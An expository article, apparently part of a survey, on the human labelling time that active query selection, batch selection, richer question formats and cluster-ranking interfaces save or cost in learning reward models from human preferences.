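The faster people label, the less time a selection rule can make them wait before it stops saving time overall. Christiano and colleagues' labellers took about four seconds per pair of short clips, so a rule that halved the number of labels would save labellers' time only if it added less than about four seconds per query. Labellers also speed up with practice. Lyu and colleagues found that the time per pair fell during the session in both groups, so a wait that is worthwhile at the start may not be later.

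The rule assumes that selected pairs take no longer to label than random ones, which may be too optimistic. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.33 between how difficult a text was for machine translation systems and how long people took to evaluate the translation. The FARPLS group's time per pair also rose slightly at the end, possibly because the system presented harder pairs last. If selected pairs take 25% longer to label, a selection method that halves the number of labels is worth a wait of at most 8.8 seconds, down from 11.7.

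If labellers can do other work while the program runs, selection costs only what the computing costs. When an hour of computing costs a tenth as much as an hour of labelling, the same rule can use up to 117 seconds of computing per query before it costs more than choosing queries at random.

### One query at a time or ten

Biyik and colleagues measured how long their programs took to generate a query. The last column applies the break-even rule with h at 11.7 seconds:

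| Task | Seconds per query, one at a time | Seconds per query, batches of ten | Labels that one-at-a-time selection must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36.4 | 2.9–3.3 | 76% |
| Tossing an object | 46.2 | 2.9–3.3 | 80% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 69.4 | 3.0–3.4 | 86% |
| Swimming | 146.3 | 2.9–3.3 | 93% |

Batch selection takes about 3 seconds of computing per query, so it saves time overall if it needs at least 20% fewer labels than random choice. One-at-a-time selection must reduce the number of labels by at least three-quarters to save time. These thresholds use the labelling time from the FARPLS study, but the simulated tasks had short trajectories that people might judge faster. If labelling took 4 seconds per query, batch selection would have to reduce the number of labels by 43%.

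The one-at-a-time program could not generate queries for the robot arm in a reasonable time because it had too many possible actions to search. In Bıyık and Sadigh's earlier experiments, one-at-a-time queries took 79 to 189 seconds and batch queries took about 4 to 6 seconds. Bıyık and colleagues also report that participants in an earlier user study had complained about the speed of this kind of system.

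However, the one-at-a-time program searched a continuous range for the best starting state and actions, while the batch program chose from 500,000 queries generated in advance. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could bias the comparison of times. They argue that the batch program would still be faster if both used the same pool, because it samples from the belief and scores the candidates only once every ten queries.

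The measured times for the batch rules differed by less than half a second per query, so most of the time probably went to the sampling and scoring they all share, which take about 30 seconds per batch. A program that repeated those steps for every query would take roughly 30 seconds per query, ten times as long as the batch method. This is close to the measured time for driving but far below the 146 seconds for swimming, where the continuous search probably caused most of the delay.

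The continuous search also gave poor results on the landing and tossing tasks, so the labeller would have waited longer for worse queries. Biyik and colleagues' batch method learned better over the first four minutes of computing than both one-at-a-time selection and random choice. At the measured speeds, four minutes allows about 80 batch queries, but only six one-at-a-time queries for driving and one for swimming.

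### What larger batches lose

A larger batch spreads the sampling and scoring over more queries but leaves fewer chances to learn from the answers. With sixty labels, batches of ten allow five updates before the last batch, and batches of thirty allow only one. The first batch is the least informed because the program has no answers yet to guide it. Bıyık and Sadigh started with a random batch, so a batch size of 50 would mean 50 random queries before selection began.

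On a simple mathematical system, Bıyık and Sadigh found that selecting queries one at a time produced more learning than any batch method for the same number of queries. In both groups of experiments, varying the batch size showed the expected trade-off between the number of queries and the time taken to generate them.

The break-even rule can show how much of this loss is acceptable. Suppose the program takes 30 seconds to prepare a batch of any size and each label takes 11.7 seconds:

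| Batch size | Waiting per query | Total time per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 41.7 seconds |
| 5 | 6 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| 10 | 3 seconds | 14.7 seconds |
| 20 | 1.5 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| 50 | 0.6 seconds | 12.3 seconds |

Selection in batches of ten could require 2.8 times as many labels as one-at-a-time selection without taking longer. Going from 10 to 50 saves only 2.4 seconds per label, so it is worthwhile only if the larger batches need less than 19% more labels. Most of the time saving therefore comes from fairly small batches.

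Sharing a batch among several people shortens the session but can increase their total waiting time. If ten people each answer one query and then wait 30 seconds for the next batch, they spend 30 person-seconds waiting per label, the same as one person answering queries selected one at a time. That time is lost unless they can do something else while they wait.

### When training takes longer than selection

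In reinforcement learning, the agent often has to retrain its policy before it can produce new behaviour, and this can take much longer than choosing queries. Kadokawa and colleagues timed DAPPER, which trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model. Each round took 13 to 14 minutes. Policy training took 12 to 13 of those minutes, and updating the reward model took only a few seconds.

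DAPPER still reached its target faster than the simpler baseline, because it needed fewer queries. Shortening policy training too much was counterproductive because, although each round became faster, the method needed more rounds and collecting queries took up most of the time. Kadokawa and colleagues ran this test on only one target and one level of labelling difficulty.

If people have to wait between labelling rounds whether or not selection is used, each label avoided saves more time. In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people labelled for three minutes at a time and then waited about two minutes while the models retrained. If each label takes 11.7 seconds, the waiting adds about 7.8 seconds per label. A selection rule that halves the number of labels, and therefore the number of rounds, could then add up to 19.6 seconds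 per query before it stopped saving time, compared with 11.7 seconds if there were no waiting.

In the language-model test by Oh and colleagues, a cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 8.95 seconds with random choice and 180.93 seconds, or 20.2 times as long, with active selection. These times cover the whole cycle, so they do not measure the scoring step alone or a labeller's wait for one query. If a cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in the training settings, active selection adds about 2.7 seconds per pair. Active selection had no consistent advantage in that test, and if n_r and n_a are equal, the break-even extra time is zero.

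### Getting more from each answer

Another way to save human time is to ask for more than one comparison at once. Richer questions take longer to answer, so a fair comparison has to count seconds as well as questions. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, therefore divide a query's expected information by its expected cost:

Information rate = expected information in bits / expected time in seconds

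A query that provides 0.3 bits of information and takes 20 seconds yields 0.015 bits per second. One that provides 0.2 bits in 10 seconds yields 0.020 bits per second, so it is the better choice even though each answer teaches the model less.

The researchers applied this idea to a program that learns to tell positive words from negative ones. People could label one word, pick and label the most positive or most negative of four, or rank all four and mark where the positive words end. The researchers timed people on each type of question and used simulated answers to find how many questions the program needed to reach 75% accuracy:

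| Type of question | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

In a word-classification task, ranking needed by far the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. Choosing queries by information rate reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with active selection that asked only for labels. Times would be different for robot videos, because a person can read four words at a glance but may have to watch four videos one after another.

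### Ranking whole clusters

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, went much further by asking people to rank whole groups of states. Their system, CLRVis, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and switch to random actions partway through each attempt. The random actions add variety, because the agent sometimes got stuck on poor behaviour without them.
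2. Represent each state by a vector. One part comes from a network that gives similar-looking images similar vectors, and another comes from the current reward model.
3. Place 2,000 states on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Ask a person to explore the map. Hovering over a point shows an image of that state. The person draws loops around groups of states that seem equally good and ranks the groups.
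5. Turn the ranking into comparisons, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy.

Every state in a higher-ranked group counts as better than every state in a lower-ranked one. With M groups of S states each, the number of comparisons is:

S² × M(M − 1) / 2

Ranking five groups of 40 states produces 16,000 comparisons, but these contain much less information than 16,000 separate answers. Five groups have only 120 possible orders, so the ranking itself provides at most 6.9 bits, although the person's choice of groups adds more.

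Some of the comparisons will also be wrong. Suppose the states in one group have true rewards of 1, 2 and 6, and those in a higher-ranked group have true rewards of 4, 5 and 7. The higher-ranked group is better on average, but two of the nine comparisons between the groups are wrong because the state with a reward of 6 is better than those with rewards of 4 and 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested CLRVis on three simulated robots. An arm called Reacher had to approach a fixed point, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to stand on its head, and a swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe. The baseline was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that compared two single states at a time. The table shows how much human time each method needed to reach the baseline's best result:

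| Task | Baseline | CLRVis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 3,345 seconds | 1,330 seconds | 2.5 times |
| HalfCheetah | 12,489 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 6.9 times |

On the swimmer, both methods quickly matched an agent trained on the true reward, so the researchers did not compare them for longer. They had expected the baseline to eventually catch up or take the lead because its labels contained no mistakes. The baseline came close but stayed slightly behind, which suggests that a large set of comparisons can still train a good reward model even if some of the labels are wrong.

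### How far to trust the speed-up

The researchers estimated the baseline's times by counting three seconds for each comparison, which a program had answered perfectly in place of a person. They took this figure from the lower end of the range that Christiano and colleagues had reported for short video clips. People may compare two still images faster.

At three seconds each, the baseline used 1,115 comparisons for Reacher and 4,163 for HalfCheetah. If each comparison took 1.5 seconds, the speed-ups would fall to about 1.3 times for Reacher and 3.5 times for HalfCheetah. CLRVis would no longer be faster if a comparison took less than 1.2 seconds for Reacher or 0.43 seconds for HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result is therefore fairly robust to a shorter comparison time, while the Reacher result is less so. The baseline also benefited from perfect answers, since real people would make mistakes.

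The use of single states is a more serious weakness. Christiano and colleagues had found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip, so a baseline with clips might have needed fewer answers. Using single states also limits CLRVis. It can learn that a robot should be upright, which is visible in one image, but not how to do a backflip, which depends on a sequence of movements.

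Most of the CLRVis results also came from simulated people. A program grouped nearby points on the map, discarded groups that were small or had widely varying true rewards, and chose groups spread evenly from low to high reward. A real person would have to find such groups by looking at the images. The researchers estimated the time per ranking by timing a person on a few rounds.

They also ran CLRVis with a real person on Reacher and the swimmer, three times each. The simulated person did about as well as the real one on Reacher and worse on the swimmer because of one bad run. They did not repeat the check on HalfCheetah, the task with the largest speed-up, because it would have taken too much human time.

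The human times run from when the map appeared to when the person submitted the ranking, so they exclude time spent waiting for the system to train the image network, draw the map and train the policy. The shorter experiments took about 6 hours of computing and the longer ones about 60. CLRVis also used less human time per training step, so it could train for longer with the same total human time. Some of its advantage may come from this extra training.

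### Comparing groups of clips with real users

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison* tested a similar idea with ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work. Its interface showed whole clips instead of single states and arranged them in a hierarchy of clusters based on dynamic time warping (DTW) distances. Users could compare two groups that the system suggested or choose their own.

The researchers first turned each comparison of two groups into every possible pair of clips, one from each group, as CLRVis does, but the policies often got stuck on poor behaviour. They therefore used only enough pairs to include every clip at least once. Comparing two groups of eight clips then gives 8 pairs instead of 64.

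Each person spent 21 minutes teaching a one-legged robot to move forward with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs:

| Average result | Ordinary pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| True reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The difference in reward was not statistically significant. Users found the group interface more efficient but harder to use, and one of the most successful participants called it more mentally demanding. Participants had 30 minutes of training with the two interfaces, longer than they spent labelling with either.

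A simulation in the same work tested whether the gain came from having more preferences. With the number of preferences held equal, groups chosen by the system led to significantly worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user, who could see the true rewards, led to better policies than ordinary pairs, but not significantly. A preference from a group comparison may therefore be less useful than a separate answer, even though the interface collects nearly twice as many preferences in the same time.
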